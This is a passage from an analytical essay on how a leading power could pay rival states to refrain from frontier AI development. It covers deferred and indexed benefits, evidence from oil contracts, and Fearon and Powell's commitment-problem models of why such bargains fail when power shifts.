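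For American, British and French companies, fields in weak-institution countries took an extra 4.0 years to reach the 66% mark after 1970 (standard error 0.7). For other companies the change was 0.5 years (standard error 1.8), so it could easily be zero. The strictest comparison, which removes differences between companies in each country and period, gives an extra delay of 2.0 years (standard error 0.8). The other companies had already been backloading before 1967, and Paltseva and colleagues conclude that the formerly protected companies caught up with them.

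Tax payments are closer to what a restrained state would receive, but the evidence on them is weaker. The protected companies started paying tax about 5 years later than before, relative to fields in strong-institution countries. But the strictest comparison gives a delay of 2.7 years with a standard error of 2.6, which is consistent with no effect. Governments in weak-institution countries did end up with a larger share of oil profits, which rose by about 20 percentage points relative to the others.

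Paltseva and colleagues also look at a case in which protection returned. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, American troops arrived in Oman, the United Arab Emirates and, later, Qatar. Fields that started up just after the troops arrived reached the 66% mark sooner than those that started up just before, and the governments' share of profits fell. Evidence from three countries is limited, but the change is in the direction the theory predicts.

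The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the March version of the same paper, Toews, Paltseva and Troya-Martínez (2026) keep a delay of two to four years but cut the estimated revenue loss from over $1 billion a year per country to $250 million. An earlier summary, FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, covers a smaller sample of 3,494 sites owned by seven large companies and reports a delay of two years and a loss of about $120 million. It also finds that the gap between weak and strong countries closes about 20 years into a relationship, which is broadly consistent with Ray's final phase. Another early version, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez's *I'll pay you later*, puts the delay at more than five years.

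It is harder to say whether backloading prevented many seizures. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of 1,535 firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced out between 1960 and 1976, a little over 4% of foreign-owned business there by book value. FREE Policy Briefs credits the low share partly to backloaded contracts, but nobody knows how high the share would have been without them.

Backloading also suits oil better than AI restraint, because the host government can collect its later share itself by taxing oil that comes out of its own ground. A restrained state would have to wait for a transfer from the payer's treasury, or from companies in the payer's territory, and could not collect the money itself.

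### Whether the payer will still pay in year 6

The obvious objection to the deferred schedule is that by year 6 the payer has had six years of restraint, has paid nothing and owes 149. Why would it pay? The payer needs a compliance condition of its own: at every date, the restraint still to come must be worth at least as much to it as the payments still to come. Write R for what a year of the state's restraint is worth to the payer. If R is constant, the condition from year 6 onwards is

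R / (1 − δ) ≥ B / (1 − δ), or simply R ≥ 14.9.

A payer with R = 12 would sign, because permanent restraint is worth 120 to it and the promise costs 79. By year 4, the remaining payments are worth 121, more than the restraint. The payer has no reason to reveal that it plans to default, because nothing is due yet and it can get two more years of restraint first. A restrained state that suspects R is about 12 should give the promise little weight.

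The objection is weaker than it looks, because a payer on the flat schedule also owes 149 in year 6 and faces the same condition from then on. The 14.9 that it pays in year 7 buys restraint in that year rather than settling a debt for the first six, and if the payer stops, the state can break out. R may also grow with the breakout payoff, because a rival with more powerful systems can do more harm. If R starts at 6 and grows by 20% a year until year 6, it reaches 17.9, and the payer has good reason to pay.

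The risk of deferring payments depends on whether the state can still break out if the payer defaults. If it can, it loses nothing from a default in year 6, when the breakout and the promised payments are both worth 149, so it doesn't need to trust the payer. But if six years of restraint have left it unable to catch up, a default leaves it with neither the payments nor the breakout. With the one-in-ten yearly chance of default assumed earlier, the deferred payments are then worth only 22 at signing, so the state would break out immediately, while the flat schedule would hold for about two and a half years. Deferral is therefore much riskier for the state if the leader keeps advancing than in a joint pause, where the state can probably still catch up.

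The models limit backloading for this reason. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company postpones payments only until further delay would make it want to renege, and in Ray's, the principal ends up with nothing to gain or lose by continuing. A real payer should stop short of that point, because otherwise a small fall in the value of restraint, or a new government that values it less, would end the payments. As Ray points out, a payer that has similar deals with several states has a further reason to keep its word, provided the other states can see who broke the agreement.

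Outside guarantees have a poor record in foreign investment. The World Bank's centre for investment disputes can issue binding awards, but Thomas and Worrall note that it can't extract more than the host is willing to pay. The Hickenlooper Amendment required the US president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property and failed to settle within six months. The United States used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the oil distribution businesses of three American companies. Sri Lanka had then already lost the aid, so it went on to take over nearly all the other oil marketers.

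A restraint agreement would need a guarantor that could act against the payer, which is usually the strongest party in the deal. When oil companies had military protection, by contrast, strong states held weaker ones to their contracts.

Instalments would give the restrained state something before year 6. Paying 5 a year from signing raises the payer's total cost from 79 to 103. The early payments don't reduce the bill in year 6 or deter a breakout then, but if the payer missed one in year 2, the state would have warning while it may still be able to act. In the 1970s the Andean Pact countries arranged ownership this way, requiring new foreign firms to sell 51% of their shares over 15 to 20 years, though they later relaxed the rule. Shares transferred on such a timetable would deter a breakout only until the last transfer.

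Escrow, in which a third party holds the payer's money, goes further. If the payer with R = 12 defaulted in year 6, it would save 149 but lose future restraint worth 120. Also forfeiting a deposit of 30 would make paying slightly better than defaulting. The deposit needs to cover only the gap between the bill and the value of restraint, so a payer that values restraint more can post a smaller deposit.

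Depositing the whole bill in advance would be far more expensive. If the account earned 11% a year, the rate implied by the discount factor, six yearly deposits of 16.9 would cover the payments permanently, at the original cost of 79. But a safe fund might earn only 3%, which would raise the deposits to 77 a year and the cost to about 360. A low return also weakens the smaller deposit. Money locked away indefinitely at 3% is worth much less to the payer than its face value, so the payer has less to lose by defaulting.

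Someone also has to decide who broke the agreement. If a forfeited deposit goes to the restrained state, the state gains by accusing the payer of default, and the payer can avoid the loss by accusing the state of cheating. Sending the forfeited money to an unrelated cause removes the state's motive but not the payer's. Whoever holds the deposit would need its own access to inspection results and would have to keep the money where the payer couldn't freeze it.

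## The case for benefits that rise with the frontier

A schedule of deferred payments makes the payer guess when the temptation will stop growing, and the restrained state breaks out if the guess is too early. An *indexed benefit* avoids the guess because it is a share of something that grows. In the running example, paying 10% of the current breakout payoff each year comes to 5 at signing, 14.9 in year 6 and, if growth continues, 21.5 in year 8. At a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 10% of a sum every year is worth the whole sum, so the state never gains by leaving, whenever growth ends, provided the breakout payoff doesn't fall later. Indexing costs more than a deferred schedule that gets the date right. If growth stops in year 6, the indexed payments are worth 116 at signing, against 79 for the deferred schedule.

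Nobody can observe a breakout payoff, so real proposals tie the benefit to something that should grow with it, such as AI models, chips, profits or company shares.

### Models and chips

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade AI benefits for international agreements, suggests offering other states models one to three generations behind the best American ones. They would use these models over a connection the provider could cut off. The aim is to draw states into a coalition on AI safety, or to secure the American lead so that US developers have room to slow down.

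A fixed lag ties the benefit to the frontier. If the value of the best model grows by 20% a year, a one-year-old model is always worth about 83% of the current one and a two-year-old model 69%, so the value of access also grows by 20% a year. But the same lag is much less generous when the frontier moves faster. If the value doubles every year, a two-year-old model is worth only 25% of the current one, and the restrained state may be able to get something nearly as good on the open market.

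*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford and Trager, models a similar trade as a repeated game between a leader and a laggard. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One discovery will be transformative, and the first state to make it wins the race, but neither knows in advance which one it will be. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery with it each time the leader makes a new one. Both states' knowledge grows while the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

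In the model, the two states split the value of the discoveries they have in common, and the leader keeps the value of the rest. A laggard that is two discoveries behind therefore gets 40% of the total value when the leader has ten discoveries and 45% when the leader has twenty.

Stafford and Trager find that this bargain can hold where cash payments fail. A laggard that accepts cash and stops its research falls further behind, until it can no longer race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the cash. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

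But the gap between the leader and the laggard has to be the right size. In one of their worked cases, both sides keep the bargain when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. The range of gaps that sustains the bargain narrows as ordinary discoveries become more valuable, and above a certain value no gap does. A benefit that rises with the frontier can therefore still fail to sustain the bargain if the frontier becomes valuable enough.

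Access to chips could rise with the frontier without a formula. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that accept international safety checks. He argues that states would keep complying because the chips are hard to stockpile: each generation is soon out of date, so states must keep buying to stay competitive.

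This only works if the agreement gives access to new generations of chips as they appear, because a quota for one specific chip model would lose value every year. Belfield also assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms drove it instead.

Belfield's agreement would secure supervision but not restraint, since a compliant state could still accumulate chips and train large models. To secure restraint, the side providing benefits could offer computing power only for running existing models, an option that *Sharing the AI Windfall* also lists. It could set the allotment as a percentage of its own capacity and keep the chips in its own data centres. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in the full GovAI study, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, that a provider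 can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed.

### Profits and shares

The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, aims to spread the gains from AI. AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of their profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a tangible fraction of world output. Above the threshold, payments would rise proportionally faster than profits. If a company owed a fifth of its profits above 100, it would pay 2 on profits of 110 and 10 on profits of 150. Below the threshold it would pay nothing, so a state that accepted restraint in return for these payments would have to wait for them, as under a deferred schedule.

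The AI Growth Bond has no threshold, because the fund would own shares and pass on the dividends. Dennis and colleagues see it partly as insurance, since the fund would gain value as AI companies did, and presumably as AI disrupted more of the economy. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a simpler version, in which the payer sets its aid as a percentage of an AI index's profits instead of a fixed sum.

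Rivals could also hold equity directly. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) and sell shares worldwide. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy in, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom argues that this would give rivals an alternative to resentment and might make them slightly less willing to race.

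A stake like that grows with the company, but a state that buys it at the market price has already paid for the growth investors expect. The shares protect the state if AI turns out to be worth more than expected, but they compensate it for restraint only if the payer gives them away or sells them below the market price.

Owning the shares deters breakout a little. Suppose a state owns 20% of a company that earns all the frontier's value, and would take 30% of that value by breaking out. Its shares would lose 30% of their value, or 6% of frontier value, so its net gain would be 24% instead of 30%. If the company could cancel the shares, the state would lose the full 20%. But Bostrom wants to make expropriation as difficult as possible, with treaty commitments and data centres spread across several countries, because otherwise foreigners would have little reason to invest. Those safeguards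 would also make it hard to cancel the shares of a state that broke out, which leaves the deterrent weak.

The proposal closest to a restraint bargain is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as work in progress. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and members would ban frontier training outside it. A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive shares, cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would be shut out of AI-related trade. Forethought wants countries outside the project to gain from it so that they have less reason to race or to steal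 its models.

The shares would rise in value with the project, and the offer of model access would probably improve too. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%, and investors could buy 23% in stages. The other 10% would go to countries in good standing, with half split equally among those countries and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, one with 1.4 billion people would get about 0.9% of the project.

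### How large the share has to be

Suppose that a state would capture 30% of the yearly value of frontier AI by breaking out alone, after allowing for costs and risks. With frontier value at 100, breaking out brings in 30 a year. After five years of 20% growth, frontier value is 249 and breaking out brings in 75. A state with a 30% share of the frontier receives the same amounts by complying, 30 in the first year and 75 after five years. Growth multiplies both sides equally and cancels out, so the compliance condition is simply

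share received ≥ share captured by breaking out.

An offer of 10% of frontier value fails on the first day, while an offer of 30% is still enough decades later. The payer no longer has to raise its percentage as the frontier grows, but it has to give up 30% from the start.

The share needed depends on how long a breakout takes. If the state needs two years to build its own systems and earns nothing in the meantime, a share of about 24% is enough with no growth, and about 27% is enough with 5% growth.

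Doubt about the payer matters much more. Take the one-in-ten yearly chance of default again, and suppose that the state can no longer catch up by then, so a default leaves it with nothing. If k is the share it receives, the condition becomes

k / (1 − 0.81(1 + g)) ≥ 0.3 / (1 − 0.9(1 + g)).

The growth rate no longer cancels. Without growth, the state needs 57% of frontier value. At 5% growth it needs 82%, and at about 6.5% it needs 100%. As with deferred payments, the state loses little from a default if it can still break out, and in that case 30% is still enough. This is another reason to keep the restrained state within reach of the frontier, as Stafford and Trager's bargain does.

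Forethought's 0.9% would not be enough to keep a state in the agreement if it could capture 30% by breaking out. The rest of the package, including trade and the threat of exclusion, would have to cover the difference. But a state with a one-in-fifty chance of capturing 30% would value a breakout at 0.6%, and could reasonably accept the shares alone. The offer therefore suits countries that were unlikely to reach the frontier.

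### When the claims add up to more than the whole

Each state's claim is based on the share of frontier value it would capture if it alone broke out. If that share is 30%, the payer that builds the systems can meet one state's claim. Three claims total 90%, which leaves the payer 10%, and four total 120%, which is more than there is to divide. If the payer keeps 52%, as the United States would in Forethought's plan, the remaining 48% covers only one claim.

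The claims can add up to more than the total because the breakouts they are based on can't all succeed. If four restrained states and the leader all raced and split the result equally, each would get 20%. But a state deciding whether to leave expects the others to stay, so it compares its benefit with 30%.

The agreement could change that expectation. Suppose any breakout ends the deal for everyone, so that a state that leaves faces a race against all the others. If the leader and three restrained states are equally strong, each would expect 25% of the gains from a race. The three restrained states' claims then come to 75%, and the leader keeps the 25% it would have expected from racing, without the expense and danger of a race. The expected shares can't add up to more than 100%, so on these terms the claims never exceed the gains available.

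The remaining parties have to be willing to carry out this threat. If one state leaves, the payer and the other two may do better by continuing without it, and each state knows this when it considers leaving. The threat is also weak against a fast breakout, because a state that gets a year's head start before the others resume could take its 30% before they catch up.

The payer could also offer states different shares, because few could capture 30%. But basing shares on what each state could take rewards dangerous capabilities. A state that receives 10% because its laboratories are weak has a reason to strengthen them before the next review. Fixing the shares at signing removes this incentive, but a state whose capabilities improve for other reasons will then be able to take more than its share.

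### When the frontier stops moving

An indexed benefit keeps pace only if the index and the breakout payoff grow together. They probably will when the leader keeps advancing, because each new system brings in revenue and raises the value of having one.

In a mutual pause, nobody releases stronger frontier systems. AI revenue can still grow as more people and companies use the existing ones, but growth slows once most potential customers have them. The payoff from a breakout may keep rising as chips and algorithms improve. Suppose wider use raises revenue by 20% a year for three years and revenue then stays level, while the amount a breakout would capture grows by 20% a year throughout. If a 30% share of revenue is enough at the start to keep a state in the agreement, it remains enough until year 3. By year 6 the state needs 52%, and by year 10 no share is enough, because it would need 107%.

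Systems that nobody has built bring in no money, so a better measure of revenue doesn't help. The payer could tie the benefit to something that keeps improving during a pause, such as the performance of models trained at the permitted limit, but would then have to find the money outside the paused industry.

Sharing technology has the same problem. If discoveries stop, a leader that is two discoveries ahead has only two left to share. New generations of chips might still arrive during a pause, so access to them could keep getting more valuable. But chips delivered to the restrained state would also make a breakout easier.

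### Accounts, budgets and trust

Even when the frontier is moving, the parties have to agree on what to measure, and profits are a poor base for calculating benefits. Dennis and colleagues cite reporting that some leading AI developers were losing money while they expanded, and Bostrom expects competition between several AGI companies to eliminate a substantial part of their potential profits. If profits are a fifth of frontier value, 30% of that value equals 150% of profits.

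Revenue is harder to hide, but companies sell AI inside search engines and office software, so someone has to decide how much of each sale counts as AI revenue. Share prices avoid some of these problems because they reflect expected profits and are public for listed companies. But they leave out most of the military value, which a government considering breakout would count.

The company accounts would usually be in the payer's territory. An index of listed companies from several countries would be harder for one government to influence, though the most valuable companies might still all be in one place. The board of governors of Forethought's project would have seats for countries that had provided more than 1% of the investment. A country whose only stake was its part of the reserved 10% would have invested nothing, so it would apparently have no seat.

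When the benefit is technology, the restrained state has to trust that the leader isn't hiding discoveries. Stafford and Trager reply that a leader usually profits from a discovery by turning it into products that others can see, and they show that the bargain can work even with imperfect monitoring. Their reply is less convincing for AI that a company uses internally to speed up its research, because there may be no product to see.

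The size of the benefits is the harder political problem. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, according to Dennis and colleagues. They also expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is when an indexed benefit would cost the most.

Supporters of the Windfall Clause answer that companies should commit early, before there are large profits to give up. Shares issued when a project is founded have a similar advantage, because no legislature has to vote on them each year. But early commitments can weaken as the money grows. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to remove the cap to attract investors. Directors may also have a legal duty to put shareholders first.

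A share large enough to restrain a strong rival would also change the balance of power. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which roughly preserves that balance, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. Very large payments that the payer can't revoke start to look like power-sharing. The essay argues that China would probably need some real power before it gave up a frontier programme, because the United States could otherwise secure China's restraint and then withdraw the benefits. A permanent 30% claim on frontier AI might persuade Beijing because it would give China that power, and Congress would reject it for the same reason.

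Poorer states have other reasons for doubt. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that "sharing" can in practice mean dependency, and that past schemes have rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, countries that supply genetic resources for medical research usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Dennis and colleagues add that if a country plans around promised benefits and the provider withdraws them, it can end up more vulnerable than if they had never been offered.

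Belfield accepts that his chip agreement could be criticised for letting only some states have a dangerous capability. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips, and that his agreement would at least give states a way to regain access. Forethought likewise calls its list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control.

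These replies mostly compare the proposals with worse alternatives. Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer poorer states to bargain for more. They suggest that India could use its large market to demand both access to frontier models and help building its own. Helping India build its own models would be hard to reconcile with restraint.

Tying benefits to the required share also disadvantages poorer countries. A state with little chance of reaching the frontier has little to gain from a breakout, so a payer that cares only about restraint can offer it almost nothing. Forethought's plan gives large poor countries more because it distributes part of the equity by population. But this leaves less equity for the few states whose restraint is expensive to buy.

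## The case that no promise can keep up

Deferred payments and indexed benefits work only if both sides keep to the terms after their relative strength has changed. Political scientists who study war have worked out when no terms, however generous, can survive such a change. The obstacle is a *commitment problem*, in which a party can't bind itself today to a promise it will later prefer to break. If frontier AI creates this problem, the speed at which one side gains on the other could matter more than the size or timing of the benefits.

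### Why a rising state can't promise to stay fair

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. If two evenly matched states dispute territory worth 100 and each would lose 10 in a war, each expects 40 from fighting, while an even split gives each 50. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments still fail to settle. They hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so each can misjudge what the other would accept. They may also fail when each knows the other's strength and resolve, because nobody can make them keep the settlement.

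A state that is growing stronger wants to avoid a costly war now, so it would gladly promise its rival a fair share forever. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, and the rival will have to give way. The rival can foresee this and may attack while its odds are still good. Fearon stresses that the rival may do so even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. On his reading, the United States fought over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over oil buyers, not because it feared an Iraqi invasion.

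In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't press too hard in the Balkans, but Austria would have had no way to hold a stronger Russia to its word. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made them more willing to risk war.

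### Powell's condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) turned this reasoning into a general test. Two parties divide a flow of benefits, and they can agree on this period's division but can't bind themselves to later ones. Either party can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. Powell's examples include war and coups, and a breakout from an AI agreement fits the same description. Bargaining must fail if every *efficient path* reaches a point where the expected shift in one party's reservation payoff over a single period is larger than the *bargaining surplus*.

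An efficient path is one in which the parties waste nothing by fighting. The reservation payoff is again what a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does, but here it covers all the years from a given point on. The bargaining surplus is the total to be divided minus the two reservation payoffs. It exists because agreeing saves the parties what conflict would waste.

Write V for the total still to be divided, M₁ for the reservation payoff of the party losing strength, M₂ for that of the party gaining it, and M₂′ for the value that M₂ is expected to have next period. The condition is

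δM₂′ − M₂ > V − (M₁ + M₂).

Suppose the parties are on an efficient path and payoffs are measured so that neither ever receives less than zero in a period. From next period on, the party gaining strength can secure M₂′ by fighting, so it must receive at least δM₂′ in today's terms. That leaves at most V − δM₂′ for the party losing strength. If M₁ is larger, that party does better by fighting now, so the parties won't stay on the path. If this happens somewhere on every efficient path, every equilibrium involves some waste. Subtracting M₂ from both sides and rearranging gives the condition above.

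The condition can be written more simply as M₁ + δM₂′ > V, which means that what one party can secure today and what the other can secure next period add up to more than there is to divide. Several restrained states can together claim more than the total because their breakouts can't all succeed, while two parties can do so because each bases its claim on the year in which it is strong.

### A worked example

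Suppose the flow is worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the total is worth 10. A conflict costs each side 1, and the winner takes the whole flow. A party that would win with probability 0.7 can secure 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, and the other side can secure 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The surplus from avoiding the conflict is 2, which is its combined cost to the two sides.

Now suppose the first party's chance of winning falls to 0.4 next year. The other side's chance rises to 0.6, and it will be able to secure 5. The most it can credibly promise is all of this year's flow, plus whatever remains next year after it takes its own 5:

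1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5.

The first party can get 6 by fighting, so it fights now. In Powell's terms, the other side's reservation payoff shifts by 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, which is more than the surplus of 2. If the first party's chance falls only to 0.6, the other side can secure 3 next year and promise up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. The shift is then only 0.7, and a deal can hold. A deal remains possible as long as the first party's chance falls no lower than about 0.46.

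Whether the party losing strength actually receives 7.3 is another matter. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival just willing to accept them, so the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The declining party then gets much less:

| Chance of winning next year | Most the other side can promise | What the party gets if the other side keeps all the savings |
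|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no change) | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.65 | 7.75 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The party fights if it gets less than 6, so under Fearon's assumption a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 is enough to make it fight. Bargaining is therefore certain to fail once Powell's condition is met, but it may fail well before that. Fearon adds that the declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms, but when the time comes, it will prefer the worse terms.

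The deal also fails because only 1 is available in the first year. Another 0.5 that year would make the promise in the 0.4 case worth 6, just enough to avert the conflict. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that loans or foreign aid can ease the problem in this way. A rich payer could likewise pay several years of benefits in advance.

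Growth in the value of AI doesn't trigger the condition by itself. If the total and both reservation payoffs grow at the same rate, and the total has a finite value, the left side of the condition is negative and the right side is zero or more, so the condition isn't met. The danger comes from a change in the balance between the parties. The earlier examples, in which the breakout payoff grew by 20% a year, could therefore describe either a harmless boom or a dangerous shift, depending on how the payer's position changed over the same years.

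### A restrained state that falls behind

If the leader keeps advancing, the restrained state loses strength. Agreeing to stay behind the frontier resembles the concession Finland refused to make to the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands, apparently to defend Leningrad, and according to Fearon, the Finns feared he would use the advantage they gave him to press for more. A state that gives up frontier AI likewise weakens its position in every later negotiation, including those over its benefits.

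Suppose a restrained state would win the whole flow with probability 0.4 if it broke out today, but only 0.1 after a year of restraint. Breaking out is worth 3 to it now and nothing next year, when the cost would equal the expected winnings. Over that year the payer's reservation payoff rises from 5 to 8, which leaves at most 2 for the state from next year on. With this year's flow of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the most the payer can promise today is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. That is less than 3, so the state breaks out at once, even though the payer hasn't missed a payment and may sincerely intend never to miss one.

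If the same fall takes five years, at six percentage points a year, the agreement holds even when the payer keeps all the savings. The payer only has to match what the state would lose by waiting another year:

| Year | State's chance if it broke out | What it could secure | Payment that keeps it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
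| 4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 5 and after | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At signing, the payments are worth 3, the same as breaking out. They fall every year and then stop, because by year 5 the state has no threat left. A treaty might promise more than this, but the state would have no way to collect it. This schedule is the reverse of backloading, which works only while the state can still leave. A state that expects to fall behind should ask for money early, or for assets that the payer can't take back. Such assets wouldn't deter a breakout, but there would be little threat of one after five years.

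A sudden jump is harder to accommodate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing everyone else, inventing new weapons or making its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The essay puts the chance of such an advantage above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. By definition, other countries could not hold a country with that advantage to its earlier promises.

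A restrained state doesn't need to be certain of this to leave. In the earlier example, the state can secure 3 today. Suppose each side's position stays the same next year unless the payer gains a decisive advantage, in which case the payer can secure 9 and the state nothing. By Powell's condition, a deal becomes impossible once the state puts the chance of a decisive advantage at about 69%. If the payer keeps all the savings from peace, the state leaves at about 26%. Few governments would put the chance for a single year that high today, but they might if a leader seemed close to automating its own research.

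The essay suggests two ways to make promises credible across such a jump. Better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. Developers could also build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help its own government disempower others. Both would have to work, and rivals would have to be able to check them, before the advantage appeared. The second would also have to keep working even though the government controls the system and may be able to retrain it.

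### A restrained state that catches up

In a joint pause, or under an agreement that supplies a restrained state with chips, the payer may be the party losing strength. In the original worked example, for instance, the payer would win a confrontation today with probability 0.7, but cheaper chips and better algorithms are improving the restrained state's chances of a successful breakout. The restrained state can promise not to ask for more, but once it is stronger, the payer will have to pay what it asks.

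Indexing makes this worse for the payer. A benefit that rises with the breakout payoff keeps the restrained state in the agreement but shrinks the payer's share. If the payer expects its chance of winning to drop to 0.4 next year, it does better by acting now, perhaps by cutting off supplies, sabotaging the state's computers or bombing its data centres. The restrained state could provoke this even while fully complying, because the payer is reacting to what the state could do later.

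The chance of a surprise attack can shift power in the same way without any growth. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that a state that holds back from attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which moves power towards the rival. Suppose a conflict destroys 20% of what the states are dividing, and striking first raises a state's chance of winning by as much as being struck first lowers it. If that change is above 12.5 percentage points and the states are patient, no division of the benefits keeps both from attacking. This matters most for a pause between equals, in which a secret project could give one side a long head start. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914, but he thinks they narrow the range of workable deals.

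Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. If two very patient states spend 20% of their resources on arming against each other, and a war would destroy 15%, at least one of them prefers war. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

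In an AI agreement, the comparable expense is inspection, intelligence work and military readiness. Benefits are different because the restrained state receives whatever the payer spends, so the two sides together lose nothing. If the benefits become too expensive, the payer can offer less, as long as the state still gains by complying. It can't recover the cost of monitoring the state in the same way.

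### What recent studies say about preventive attack

The American research organisation RAND has published several studies of the race to AGI, including a 2025 collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, to which Fearon contributed. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China.

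*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) addresses the question of attack most directly. It considers three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AI could lead to war and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

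Powell's condition slightly supports the same conclusion. In the worked example, a party with a 0.7 probability of winning today fights if it expects that probability to fall by more than 24 percentage points in a year. A party with a 0.4 probability fights only if it expects a fall of more than 28 points, because the weaker party has less to gain from a fight. If this is right, a payer at the frontier is somewhat more likely to attack a restrained state that is catching up than the restrained state is to attack the payer.

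The newsletter Import AI, which attributes the study to RAND, concludes from it that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for advisers, because a government that doesn't understand what AI could do may sign a bad agreement, while one that does may become more willing to attack. The role of belief is also a reason to treat the low estimate as provisional, since leaders' beliefs could change quickly after a striking result.

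Other researchers want to reduce what a state would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, argue that states would race all-out because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In Powell's terms, a state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would keep a higher reservation payoff, and the shift would be smaller.

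*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to MAIM, a scheme in which great powers would threaten to attack each other to enforce controls on AI. Such threats can deter a breakout, but they also keep both sides ready to attack, and a state gaining strength innocently may look much like one preparing to break out.

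### How fast is too fast

Powell doubts that shifts between states are often large enough to cause war in this way. In his 2004 article, he recalls his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth are too small, but he admits that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find. In a later survey, he adds that a declining state can offset some of its loss of power by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics. When Democrats expected their control to be temporary, for example, they were more likely to pass laws that make agency policies harder to change. But legislatures have fixed rules under which a few seats can shift a great deal of power at once, and international politics usually has no such rules.

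Slow change also leaves room for adjustment. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon studied two states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger, so each concession leads to further demands. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states never fight. The rising state asks for a little more each time, and the other always finds it just worth accepting. The five-year schedule above works the same way, and the peace is no better for the weaker side.

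The result changes if power jumps at some point, as it might when one state takes a mountain pass. If the gaining state sets the terms, a jump of any size can cause war between patient states. Powell shows that it takes a larger jump to cause war if the losing state sets the terms. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, for example, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. This is a reason to give the weaker party in an AI agreement a strong say in any review of the terms, perhaps a veto over cuts to its benefits.

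More frequent reviews help only if the stronger party shares the savings from peace. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 over a year breaks Powell's condition if the parties bargain annually. Monthly bargaining splits it into twelve falls of 0.025, which makes a deal possible again. But if the stronger party keeps all the savings, monthly bargaining fails too, because each month's benefits are also only about a twelfth as large.

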